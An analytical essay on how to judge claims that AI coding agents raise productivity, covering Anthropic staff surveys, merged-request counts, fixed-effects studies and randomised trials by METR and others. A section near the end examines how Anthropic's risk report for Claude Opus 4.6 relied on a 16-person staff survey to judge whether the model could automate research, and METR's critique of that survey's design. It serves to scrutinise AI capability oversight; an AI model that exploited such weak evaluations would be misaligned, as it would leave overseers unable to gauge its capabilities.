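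The staff also don't pay for what they use. Developers charge business customers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent can use millions of them. According to the notes on Cherny's interview, some Anthropic engineers spend "hundreds of thousands per month in tokens", presumably in dollars. By contrast, the research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Uber used up its annual budget for coding agents in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Kay's *Tesla Caps Employee AI Spend at $200 per Week After Adoption Push* reports a similar limit at Tesla, where engineers had often been using thousands of dollars' worth a week.

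Free use pushes measured gains up. Suppose that an engineer's first $5,000 of tokens each month produces work worth $13,000, and another $20,000 of tokens produces work worth only $6,000 more. A firm that pays the bill should stop at $5,000. An engineer who never sees a bill may carry on, and will then truthfully report $19,000 of extra work, almost half as much again as the paying firm would get. The extra tokens have cost more than they brought in, but a survey about productivity doesn't record the cost. (Anthropic's own cost per token is presumably below the price it charges, so it makes sense for its staff to use more than a customer would.)

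Fortune (2026) reports that Cherny tells customers worried about cost to compare the bill with what they would have paid an engineer for the same work. That comparison is sensible for work the customer would otherwise have paid someone to do, but less helpful for the 27% of Claude-assisted work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Claude Code also suits the people who built it. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny says that most of the team works on coding and "we just build for ourselves". When the tool handles a task badly, an engineer at Anthropic can complain to the colleague who wrote it. Cherny also describes the team's own codebases as new and "pretty simple", and accepts that coding is not yet "solved" for large customers with complicated ones. This makes Anthropic's results too optimistic for a bank with 30-year-old software, though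 the difference could be slight for a new company with a small codebase. It is less clear whether results from Anthropic's research teams are too optimistic, because their code may be much harder to work on than Cherny's. In the 2025 interviews, one employee described a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacked so much background about the team's code that doing the job by hand was easier.

People who join an AI company are likely to be interested in AI and probably try harder than most to make it work, which raises their gains. They are also likely to be strong programmers, which may lower their gains because they need less help. Among the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, commits rose by a much smaller percentage for the most active than for the least active. Cherny has noticed something similar, and mentions that an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter were among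 the winners of a recent Claude hackathon. However, winning a hackathon doesn't show that someone has become more productive at work, and electricians who enter one aren't typical of their trade. Still, elite engineers don't necessarily gain more than everyone else, so the net direction of this bias is unclear.

Finally, many of the staff own part of the company. Sacra, an investment-research firm, reports that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $183 billion in September, a period that includes the survey. It also reports that current and former employees could sell $5–6 billion of shares in February 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists a requirement that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating", which surveyed staff who own shares wouldn't meet.

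Employees' equity in the developer probably affects what they report more than what they produce. In a productivity survey, it should push answers up, though this may come more from general loyalty than from calculation, because one person's answer can hardly move the share price. In a survey for a risk report, it may push answers down, because the convenient answer there is that the model is not yet very capable.

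### Whether early adopters show what comes later

Anthropic knows that its staff are unusual, and argues that this is part of the reason to study them. It says their experience may be an "instructive harbinger" of wider change, but accepts that the findings "likely don't generalize" to other organisations for now. Cherny makes a stronger claim in the Platformer interview, saying "Our team is an early indicator of what's happening in engineering". In support, Cherny cites a show of hands at Y Combinator, a start-up funder, where about half of a couple of hundred founders indicated that Claude Code wrote all their code.

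The argument works only if Anthropic's lead comes mostly from things that other firms will eventually get. They will get better models, and they may get tools that handle old codebases well. They may not get cheap tokens, since 404 Media reports that Adobe and other large companies were ending unlimited access to Claude because of the cost. Enthusiasm is harder to pass on, so if Anthropic's staff gain more because they like experimenting with AI, a bank could have the same model two years later and still gain less.

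Research on household energy use gives good evidence that early adopters can mislead in this way. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) covers 111 randomised trials of the Opower energy-saving programmes, involving 8.6 million American households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even though they drew on detailed household data. Utilities in more environmentally minded areas tended to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded to it more. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy. Each early trial was sound, but randomising households within a site did not make that site typical.

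The analogy with AI is imperfect because AI models are improving quickly. Late adopters may gain less from any given model and still see larger gains than Anthropic had in 2025, because they will start with a much better model. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that others will eventually see gains this large than the claim that they would see them from the same model.

METR's survey of outsiders allows a rough test of how far ahead Anthropic's staff were. The median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. If the gain grew steadily, it passed 1.5 times in June or July 2025, about when Anthropic's staff reported an average of 1.5. On this evidence, Anthropic had no lead then, but it may have had one by March 2026, since its research staff estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos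 Preview. The outsiders' median for speed was 3 times, however, and speed may be closer than value to what Anthropic's staff had in mind.

The comparison mixes medians with means and uses answers to differently worded questions, and the outsiders were hardly typical either. Half of them regularly used Claude Code, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff replied at a much higher rate and reported the smallest gains of any group. This could be because enthusiasts inflated the other results, but METR thinks it more likely that its staff gave lower estimates because they know how badly people overestimated AI's help in its earlier trial.

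Anthropic's staff seem to have been fairly representative of keen users elsewhere, perhaps a few months ahead of them at most in 2025. A bank can learn little from them about programmers who have never volunteered for anything involving AI. It would learn more by giving Claude Code to some of its own teams, chosen at random, under the spending limit it intends to keep.

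## Ask what the figure is compared with

In support of its 2025 staff survey, Anthropic cites a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer from before to after it adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation. The company was growing so quickly that Claude Code is unlikely to have been the only thing that changed.

### The 67% rise

A faster testing system would let engineers merge more requests. Extra computing power would too, if researchers used it to run more experiments and each one needed some code. A manager who sets a target for merged requests will probably get more of them. Engineers may also start to split their work into smaller changes, which are easier to review, and this raises the count even if they write no more code.

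Hiring can instead make the figure too low. Suppose 100 engineers merge 10 requests a week each, and their company hires another 100 who merge only 6 each while they learn the codebase. The average falls from 10 to 8, although nobody has slowed down. If Claude Code then raises the average to 16.7, the company will report a rise of 67% from the original 10, but its engineers are merging 109% more than the same people would have without it.

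These influences multiply:

measured ratio = AI factor × factor for everything else.

Suppose, for illustration, that other changes at Anthropic would have raised merged requests by 20% without Claude Code. Claude Code then accounts for a factor of 1.67 / 1.20 = 1.39, or a 39% gain. Subtracting 20 from 67 would overstate the gain as 47%, because the 67% is measured from the old level and Claude Code's contribution from a level 20% higher. Suppose also that the average request became 15% smaller and that a request's value is proportional to its size. The factor then drops to 1.39 × 0.85 = 1.18.

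Both adjustments are illustrative and neither comes from Anthropic. Other guesses, just as easy to defend, give very different answers:

| Effect of other changes on merged requests | AI factor if requests are 15% smaller | AI factor if requests are the same size | AI factor if requests are 15% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer | 1.77 | 2.09 | 2.40 |
| None | 1.42 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| 20% more | 1.18 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
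| 40% more | 1.01 | 1.19 | 1.37 |

The survey's average gain of 50% is well within this range, but almost any other answer the staff might have given would be too. The count therefore does little to confirm the survey.

Still, some evidence supports Anthropic's reading. The company has reported that code per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, so a sudden background rise of 20% or 40% would have been unusual. Staff also recalled using AI tools in 28% of their work a year before the survey, so the "before" period probably included some AI use. If they were already using those tools before Claude Code arrived, the 67% leaves out whatever the tools had contributed and understates the total effect of AI, even if it overstates the effect of Claude Code.

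### Following the same people

A comparison group can reveal changes that affect everyone. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, studied 669 developers before and after AI agents began to contribute to their projects. The developers' code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agents. Without this second group, readers could have attributed the changes to the agents. The one large change that seemed to come from the agents was that developers' pull request descriptions grew 77% longer.

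Anthropic used a comparison group in its most careful study of its own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combines employment records with usage logs and measures of output for several kinds of job. Some of the results, which the company published in October, are still simple before-and-after comparisons. For instance, commits per engineer reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level, and sales staff each closed more deals. The sales figure can't isolate the effect of AI, because Anthropic's revenue was surging at the time, and salespeople close more deals when demand is high, with or without an AI assistant.

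For code, Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time, and found that their output rose as they adopted AI agents. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains the method. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers then compared 192 adopters with 74 engineers who hadn't adopted, using a model with "two-way fixed effects", which works roughly like this:

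a person's output in a month = that person's usual level + the company-wide level for that month + the gain from adoption, if the person has adopted + chance.

Suppose Ana makes 40 commits in February, adopts an agent, and makes 90 in March, while Ben, who never adopts one, goes from 30 to 45. Ana's commits rose by 50 and Ben's by 15, so the model's estimate of the agent's effect is the difference, 35 commits. Ana has always been more productive than Ben, but that doesn't affect the estimate because the model compares each of them with their own past. A new testing system doesn't affect it either if it helps them equally.

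The method also removes the effect of hiring, a large problem at Anthropic, because changes in staff can't affect a comparison of Ana in March with Ana in February. Park notes that the company tripled in size within a year, so at least two thirds of its staff must have been in their first year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that the share of junior employees in technical departments had also fallen, from 21% in early 2025 to 14%. If juniors produce half as much as their colleagues, that shift alone would raise average output by about 4%.

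The method can't control for Ana's choice of month. Perhaps she spent February planning a new service and March building it. She would have written more code in March anyway, and the start of a big coding job is also a natural time to try an agent. The model's estimate of the agent's effect would then include the effect of the new project. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption wasn't random. It helps to check the months before adoption, because if adopters' output was already growing faster than everyone else's, something other than the agent was causing the difference. But that check would miss Ana's project, because she started building it in the month she adopted the agent.

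The output of the 74 non-adopters may also be a poor guide to how the adopters' output would have changed without agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible" and to use Claude for everything. Engineers who opened fewer than five agent sessions a month despite this pressure may have been moving into management or doing work that agents handled badly.

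Adopters can also affect the people they are compared with. Somebody has to review the extra code, and if Ben spends his afternoons reading what Ana's agents wrote, he will write less himself. The gap between them then widens, and the model counts the whole gap as Ana's gain. The model can also understate gains. A simple version compares later adopters partly with early ones, and if the early adopters are still speeding up, the later ones will seem to gain too little.

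Wilmers and colleagues were similarly careful about quality. They compared agent-written and human-written code from the same person, month and part of the codebase, and found no difference in how often engineers later deleted or reverted it. This is good evidence that agents weren't filling the codebase with bad code, but weaker evidence that they code as well as people, because engineers choose which tasks to give them. In the 2025 interviews, Anthropic's staff described delegating tasks that were low-stakes or easy to check, and code for such tasks should be deleted or reverted less often.

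The October study makes it unlikely that hiring or company-wide changes explain the whole rise in code per engineer. It doesn't show how much of each person's rise came from the agent and how much came from whatever led that person to start using it.

### Other ways to build a comparison

Comparing whole firms avoids some of these difficulties. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared each firm's changes with those at other firms over the same period. If Ana's agents make more work for Ben at the same firm, the average includes the time he loses. They found that coding productivity rose more than software output. For agents, they attribute the gap to code review, which took longer and required more revisions. But firms, too, choose when to adopt the tools, and one that is about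 to expand may buy them as part of that plan.

Microsoft has published a study of its own engineers that is closer to Anthropic's. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of them in early 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and Copilot CLI, a similar agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. They estimate that adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the rise lasted for all four months of the study.

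In their data, engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week over the previous three months had 34% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. An engineer's odds were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager were already using it. A company that simply compared users with non-users would therefore credit the agent for output that was due to its users already being busier, and perhaps to their teams' habits.

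Microsoft's engineers had already had AI help in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is a gain over older AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues warn that their result concerns the new agents, not AI tools in general. The same caution applies to any recent figure from a company whose staff have used AI for years, because working without the new tool no longer means working without AI.

Microsoft's 24% and Anthropic's 67% are both based on merged pull requests after the arrival of Claude Code or a similar tool, but the gap between them doesn't prove much. It is about what one would expect if a before-and-after comparison had inflated Anthropic's figure. Or Anthropic's engineers may have gained more, because they had newer codebases and worked near the people who built the tool. Before-and-after comparisons also don't always produce large numbers. Murphy-Hill and colleagues mention one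 that found no change in the commits of 39 developers over two years.

### When managers order the result

A before-and-after figure is especially hard to interpret when developers were given a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

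The order, the AI tools and the firm's review process all changed the developers' work over the same period. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the study, the firm also began approving some requests automatically. He and colleagues conclude that the firm kept pace mainly by bypassing human reviewers, who didn't become faster. A firm that relaxed its review rules would probably merge more requests even if people still wrote all the code.

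The developers also knew which number their managers were watching, and they could have doubled it by splitting the same work into changes half the size. The low rate of reverts doesn't rule this out, since the smaller changes would work just as well.

Still, the order can hardly explain everything. Few firms would have dared to demand a doubling before AI could write code, and few developers could have managed one by working harder. He and his colleagues also found that AI-written requests were no less likely than others to get a human review. If total requests doubled while the reviewed share fell from 89% to 68%, people were reviewing about 1.5 times as many requests as before, which seems unlikely if the firm was only gaming its own target.

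The firm could have separated the effect of the tools from the effect of the order by giving both to some teams and only the tools to others. Without that comparison, another company can learn from the doubling only what happened when one firm combined AI with heavy pressure and lighter human review. A company that wants only the AI shouldn't expect the same result.

### Letting chance decide

Technology companies know how to run trials with control groups. In 2022, Microsoft gave GitHub Copilot to some of its engineers while others had to wait, and in 2024 Google randomly assigned engineers to do a set programming task with or without AI. Those tools were much weaker than today's agents, so the trials are now useful mainly for showing that a large company can withhold a tool from some of its staff for a while and still get its work done. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, some trials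 in real workplaces found no significant change in merged pull requests, while another found a significant rise.

Anthropic took part in a trial of this kind in 2026, though with social scientists instead of its own engineers. The trial began with a survey of 1,260 researchers who work with quantitative data, Anthropic wrote when it published the first results. MIT ran the study and invited researchers from third-year PhD students to full professors. It offered half the participants two months of Claude Code on accounts that Anthropic had donated, and paid the others for taking part.

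Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave coding agents to 400 people, chosen at random from a group who hadn't yet adopted them. The researchers also followed about 250 people who had adopted agents on their own, so the study offers a rare direct look at how people who choose to adopt agents differ from those who don't. The voluntary adopters had produced more research than the non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. But after six months, the 400 people given access had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group and had submitted or posted no more papers.

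If Anthropic had studied only the voluntary adopters, it could have published an impressive figure for how much more research people produce with coding agents. Much of the adopters' lead over other researchers may have existed before they used an agent, since productive researchers have more data to clean and perhaps more curiosity about new tools. The adopters may also have gained more from agents than the people in the trial did, because someone who expects a large benefit will probably have bought a subscription already, and the trial excluded everyone who had. Either way, it would be a mistake to tell a department that its remaining staff will produce as much as the adopters once they have the same software.

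The absence of extra papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because research in the social sciences often takes years. Most papers that the participants submitted within six months must have been under way before the trial began. The 14% may overstate the benefit, because an agent that makes the first week's work painless may lead people to start projects that they will later abandon.

People in the control group could also use AI, and many did. For data cleaning, 34% of those with free access used AI, against 25% of the control group. The shares were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for checking whether results were robust. The trial therefore compared two groups that both used AI, one somewhat more than the other, which dilutes the estimate.

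To see how large this dilution can be, suppose a tool raises each user's output by 50%, and 70% of the treatment group and 30% of the control group use it. Average output is then 1.35 times the no-AI level in the treatment group and 1.15 times in the control group. The trial would report a gain of about 17% (1.35 / 1.15 ≈ 1.17), well below the 50% gain for people who use the tool.

To undo the dilution, economists divide the difference in output by the difference in use. Among the social scientists, the two groups' use of AI differed by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task. If the extra users alone accounted for the 14% rise, each would have had to start 1.3 to 2 additional projects for every one started by an average member of the control group, which seems too many. Free access probably also changed how existing AI users worked, for example by moving them from a chatbot to an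 agent that could run the analysis itself. The usage figures miss that kind of change because they record only whether people used AI for a task.

The trial's designers had reason to follow people for years, because papers take a long time. But regular use of coding agents among the social scientists surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. The longer a trial lasts, the more of its control group will have adopted the tool by the end.

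### When people refuse to be controls

A trial can forbid its control group to use AI, but it is hard to find people who will agree to that. METR had this problem in a trial it began in August 2025, a follow-up to an earlier one in which AI had slowed experienced developers down. It published the new results in February 2026 with a warning that they were unreliable (METR, 2026).

In the follow-up, 57 developers described more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects before being told, at random, whether they could use AI on each one. The ten who had been in the earlier trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). By these estimates, the two groups worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

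Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, though the share of tasks withheld may have been much smaller. Holding back tasks probably reduced the measured gains further. One developer admitted to avoiding any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

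Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change its result. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. If AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, all ten take 38 hours instead of 50, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI helps with most, the trial will find a saving of only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

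Developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, leaving those tasks out will make the average time without AI look too short and the benefit of AI too small.

It is less clear which way some other flaws in the trial skew the estimate. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't quite comparable. METR still considers its estimate a likely lower bound on the gain for these developers, but describes the data as "only very weak evidence" of how much the gain has grown since early 2025. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which fewer people might refuse.

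METR offered developers $50 an hour for work they had chosen themselves, and some turned it down to avoid working without AI. They evidently valued AI quite highly, but that doesn't mean it made them much faster. One participant compared going back to the old way with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and people take taxis to avoid walking as well as to save time.

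## Test what rests on self-report

The comfort of working with AI can also distort people's estimates of how much faster it makes them. Most people who give such an estimate have never had a chance to check it. Several of the best-known figures depend on estimates of this kind, including the 50% gain and the fourfold output that Anthropic's staff reported.

### What the respondent has to work out

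Suppose an engineer spends three hours writing a program with an AI agent. She can report those three hours fairly accurately, but to report a speedup she also has to estimate how long the program would have taken her without the agent. If she estimates nine hours, the speedup is 3 times, but if she estimates five, it is only about 1.7 times.

Her error can go in either direction. People often underestimate how long a job will take, which would make her gain look too small. But her gain would look too large if she pictured writing the agent's whole program by hand, with its tests and charts, when she would have settled for something rougher. The longer she works with AI, the less recent her experience of working without it.

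She may also judge time by effort. Waiting for an agent is less tiring than typing code and hunting for errors, so work done with an agent can feel faster than it was.

Self-reported speed gains can also mislead when people use AI for easy tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR imagines someone using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If he spends four hours of a 40-hour week on it, and AI does nothing for his other work, the week's output would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI. He can truthfully report a speed gain of 3.9 times, although AI's only contribution was a website he could have done without. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been reporting the speed gain on the tasks they do now, not on the tasks they would have done anyway.

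A respondent also can't easily see the work AI creates for other people. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* mentions research by the software company Workday, which found that longer reviews of AI-generated material offset much of the time employees reported saving. If a manager uses AI to produce a plan in ten minutes and two subordinates each spend an hour correcting it, the manager may honestly report saving time even though the firm may have lost time overall.

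Finally, the employer usually reads the answers. Platformer also describes a survey of 5,000 office workers by the consulting firm Section, in which two thirds of rank-and-file employees said that AI saved them at most two hours a week, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight. Executives may really save more because their work is different, but they also have more to gain from AI's success. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution told Platformer that many workers worry about their jobs. An engineer at an AI developer could overstate the time saved out of loyalty to the product, or understate it for fear that the team will be cut. Anonymity would weaken both pressures, but Anthropic asked for names in its 2025 survey.

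### METR's 2025 trial

None of this shows how large the errors are. Measuring them requires collecting people's beliefs about AI and timing the same people with and without it. METR did this in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, each working on a large open-source project (one whose code anyone can read). They had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

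Each developer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. Because the developers defined every task before the random choice, splitting one job into several or adding lines of code couldn't make them look more productive with AI.

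For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results work out like this:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%.

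The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is firmer than the evidence that AI slowed them down. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, which only just excludes no effect. But even with a 2% slowdown, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken 102 minutes with it, and the developers believed it had taken 80.

Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 is a perfect match, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the difference that AI made.

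METR's study casts doubt on self-report, but the times it measured were also self-reported. However, the developers only had to note how long they had spent on a task they had just finished, and METR had screen recordings of much of the work. They didn't have to imagine doing the same task without AI, because a coin toss decided which tasks allowed AI, and METR could compare the two groups. People can apparently report how long a task took and still badly misjudge how much AI changed that time.

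Becker and colleagues looked in the recordings for causes of the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing what it produced. They also spent somewhat more time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which would explain why slower work felt faster, but the researchers rate the evidence that anyone traded speed for ease as unclear. They found support for five of 21 possible causes, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and their over-optimism about AI, which presumably led them to use it where it didn't help.

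The obvious faults in the study's design don't explain the slowdown. The developers were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry, but that was equally true of the tasks they did without AI. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount. The published slowdown of 19% is also smaller than the 34% in the plain averages, because it corrects for the AI tasks having been slightly harder.

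### How much of the trial still applies

In its own 2025 study, Anthropic responds to the trial by arguing that its staff choose which tasks to delegate to Claude, and tend to do themselves the kind of work on which METR's developers lost time. That is a reasonable argument against expecting a slowdown at Anthropic, but a weaker defence of the survey. METR's developers could also choose not to use AI when they thought it wouldn't help, and in the recordings METR examined, they used it on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. Choosing helps only people who can tell where AI saves time, and these 16 developers mostly couldn't. Anthropic's staff had more practice with agents and may well have chosen better, but the survey can't confirm this because it relies on their own judgement of how much time AI saves.

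The 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate of what AI does to programmers' speed. The trial that found it used models from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better ones might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. METR's later trial had problems with missing people and tasks, but its results point towards a speedup, and METR thinks it likely that developers got more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

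Developers may still misjudge their speed, because better models don't make it any easier to imagine a week's work without them. But it would be a mistake to treat the size of the error as a constant. The developers thought the work had taken 80 minutes when it had taken 119, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing other self-reports by 1.5 would shrink the fourfold output in Anthropic's March 2026 poll to 2.7 and eliminate the 50% gain in its 2025 survey. That correction would rest on one study of 16 people, using tools that few now use. METR believes it is the only study to have compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

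An error of that size also matters less as the true gain grows. A programmer who thinks AI saves 20 minutes in 100 could easily be wrong that it saves any time. One who says a two-week task now takes a morning may be wrong about the two weeks, but is probably right that the gain is large.

### What 349 technical workers reported

Despite its doubts about surveys, METR ran its own between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. It questioned 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The main innovation was to ask about speed and value separately. The median reported gain was 3x for speed and, depending on how METR asked, between 1.4x and 2x for value.

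METR asked respondents in three ways how AI affected the value of their work. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to be nearly equivalent, so that someone who answers "two months" should also answer "half", but the answers differed by a meaningful amount. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but it didn't clearly find that either.

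The figures of 1.4 and 2, which mean gains of 40% and 100%, come from the same people describing the same month. Readers can't see this source of error when a developer publishes one number from one question. Estimates of speed and value differ even more, so a reader who sees "3 times" should find out which one the staff meant.

METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, probably because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it. METR also says that they may have corrected too far, that their work may differ from other people's, or that they may be less free to switch to tasks where AI helps most. If knowing about the trial did lower their answers, then self-reports depend partly on what respondents have read about other people's mistakes, and two equally productive engineers could give quite different figures.

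### What consistent answers can show

METR checked each person's answers for contradictions, such as claiming longer experience with AI agents than with AI tools of any kind. It gave points for contradictions and dropped the 10 people with the most points. About a third of the original respondents had none. The most common problem was a breakdown of working time that added up to an impossible total. Among the remaining respondents, the different measures of value were moderately correlated.

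Checks like these can catch people who rush through the form or misread a question. They can also show that a respondent has a reasonably settled belief, but not that the belief is true. The developers in the 2025 trial gave highly consistent answers, estimating a saving of 24% beforehand and 20% afterwards, but their work actually took longer with AI. Respondents may also guess that a survey contains such checks and make their answers match.

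As another kind of check, METR asked people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. That suggests people value the tools highly, but METR considers it weak evidence about productivity. Some people offered more than their estimated salary, and the employer gets most of the benefit of faster work.

Comparing the answers with outside evidence is more informative. METR looked closely at the seven people who had put their value gain at 10 times or more on at least two questions. Two had produced public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both were exaggerating. It was somewhat suspicious of two more, because what they said agents had done for them didn't fit its own sense of what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in output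 than in value. It couldn't judge the remaining two. Extreme answers are probably the most exaggerated, so this doesn't show that the median is wrong, and METR calls averages as high as those in its survey "not implausible".

Researchers can also avoid relying on respondents' own estimates. When METR studied its staff's coding sessions, it had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates couldn't be skewed by a developer's pleasant memories of the work or wish to impress a manager. But they were still guesses, because nobody had done the work by hand, and they gave full credit for tasks that were worth doing only because AI had made them quick.

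Despite these faults, surveys are cheap, can cover a whole company in a week, and can collect information that logs don't record. They work best as one source among several. Relying on them is riskier when a company has to make an important decision and has little other evidence.

### When a staff survey decides a safety question

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, for which it had to judge whether the model was close to fully automating research and development. Most of its autonomy tests no longer helped because the models had reached the top of the scale, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

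The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven participants chose the lowest option, and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

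METR reviewed this evidence and concluded that the survey provided little information about the level of risk. According to the full review, for which METR saw the questionnaire, the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would all have ticked that box whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%. A company can't infer "very low risk" from those answers, however honest and well informed its staff are. METR rates this a significant issue, and it is the most damaging of its criticisms because it would apply equally to a survey of 1,600 people.

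METR seems right to treat the small sample as a minor issue. If the 16 had been a random sample and had all agreed, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed (the upper end of a 95% interval). But the aim was to find out what a model could do rather than to count opinions, and colleagues who have all used it for the same few weeks may all be wrong in the same way. METR especially doubted that people could judge the most anyone might get out of a model they had barely used.

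The survey's framing was another minor issue. Its title named ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards, and its first line described staff's answers as a main input for deciding whether that level applied. The key question came under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

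Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other eleven might also have misread the threshold, perhaps by imagining a harder one. Correcting mistakes on only one side pushes the result towards the other, even if every correction is right. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

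One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that the accurate summary was that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one hadn't answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, and left the point out of an updated version of its review.

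The survey's question was also too narrow. A model that can't replace a junior researcher might still run all the experiments while people decide what to study. METR points out that this could speed up AI progress enormously.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic had warned that such assessments would become "substantially more ambiguous", and arguably they already had, since five of 16 people needed a second conversation.

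### Twelve times faster, or twice

By October 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, which they answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which was then studying the company from the inside, treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

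The poll has most of the weaknesses described above and a few of its own. Colleagues on Slack can normally see how others have voted before they vote. A few enthusiasts can also raise the average a lot. If eight people in ten choose 4x and the other two choose 44x, the average is 12x. In the March poll, staff estimated how much they produced, not how fast they worked, so the two results don't show that the gain tripled in seven months.

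But even a perfect poll could differ from METR's figure. The staff were describing their own work, presumably compared with doing it without AI. METR was describing progress on the company's models, compared with an earlier period when the staff already had some help from AI. Its figure also includes every cause of faster progress, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest.

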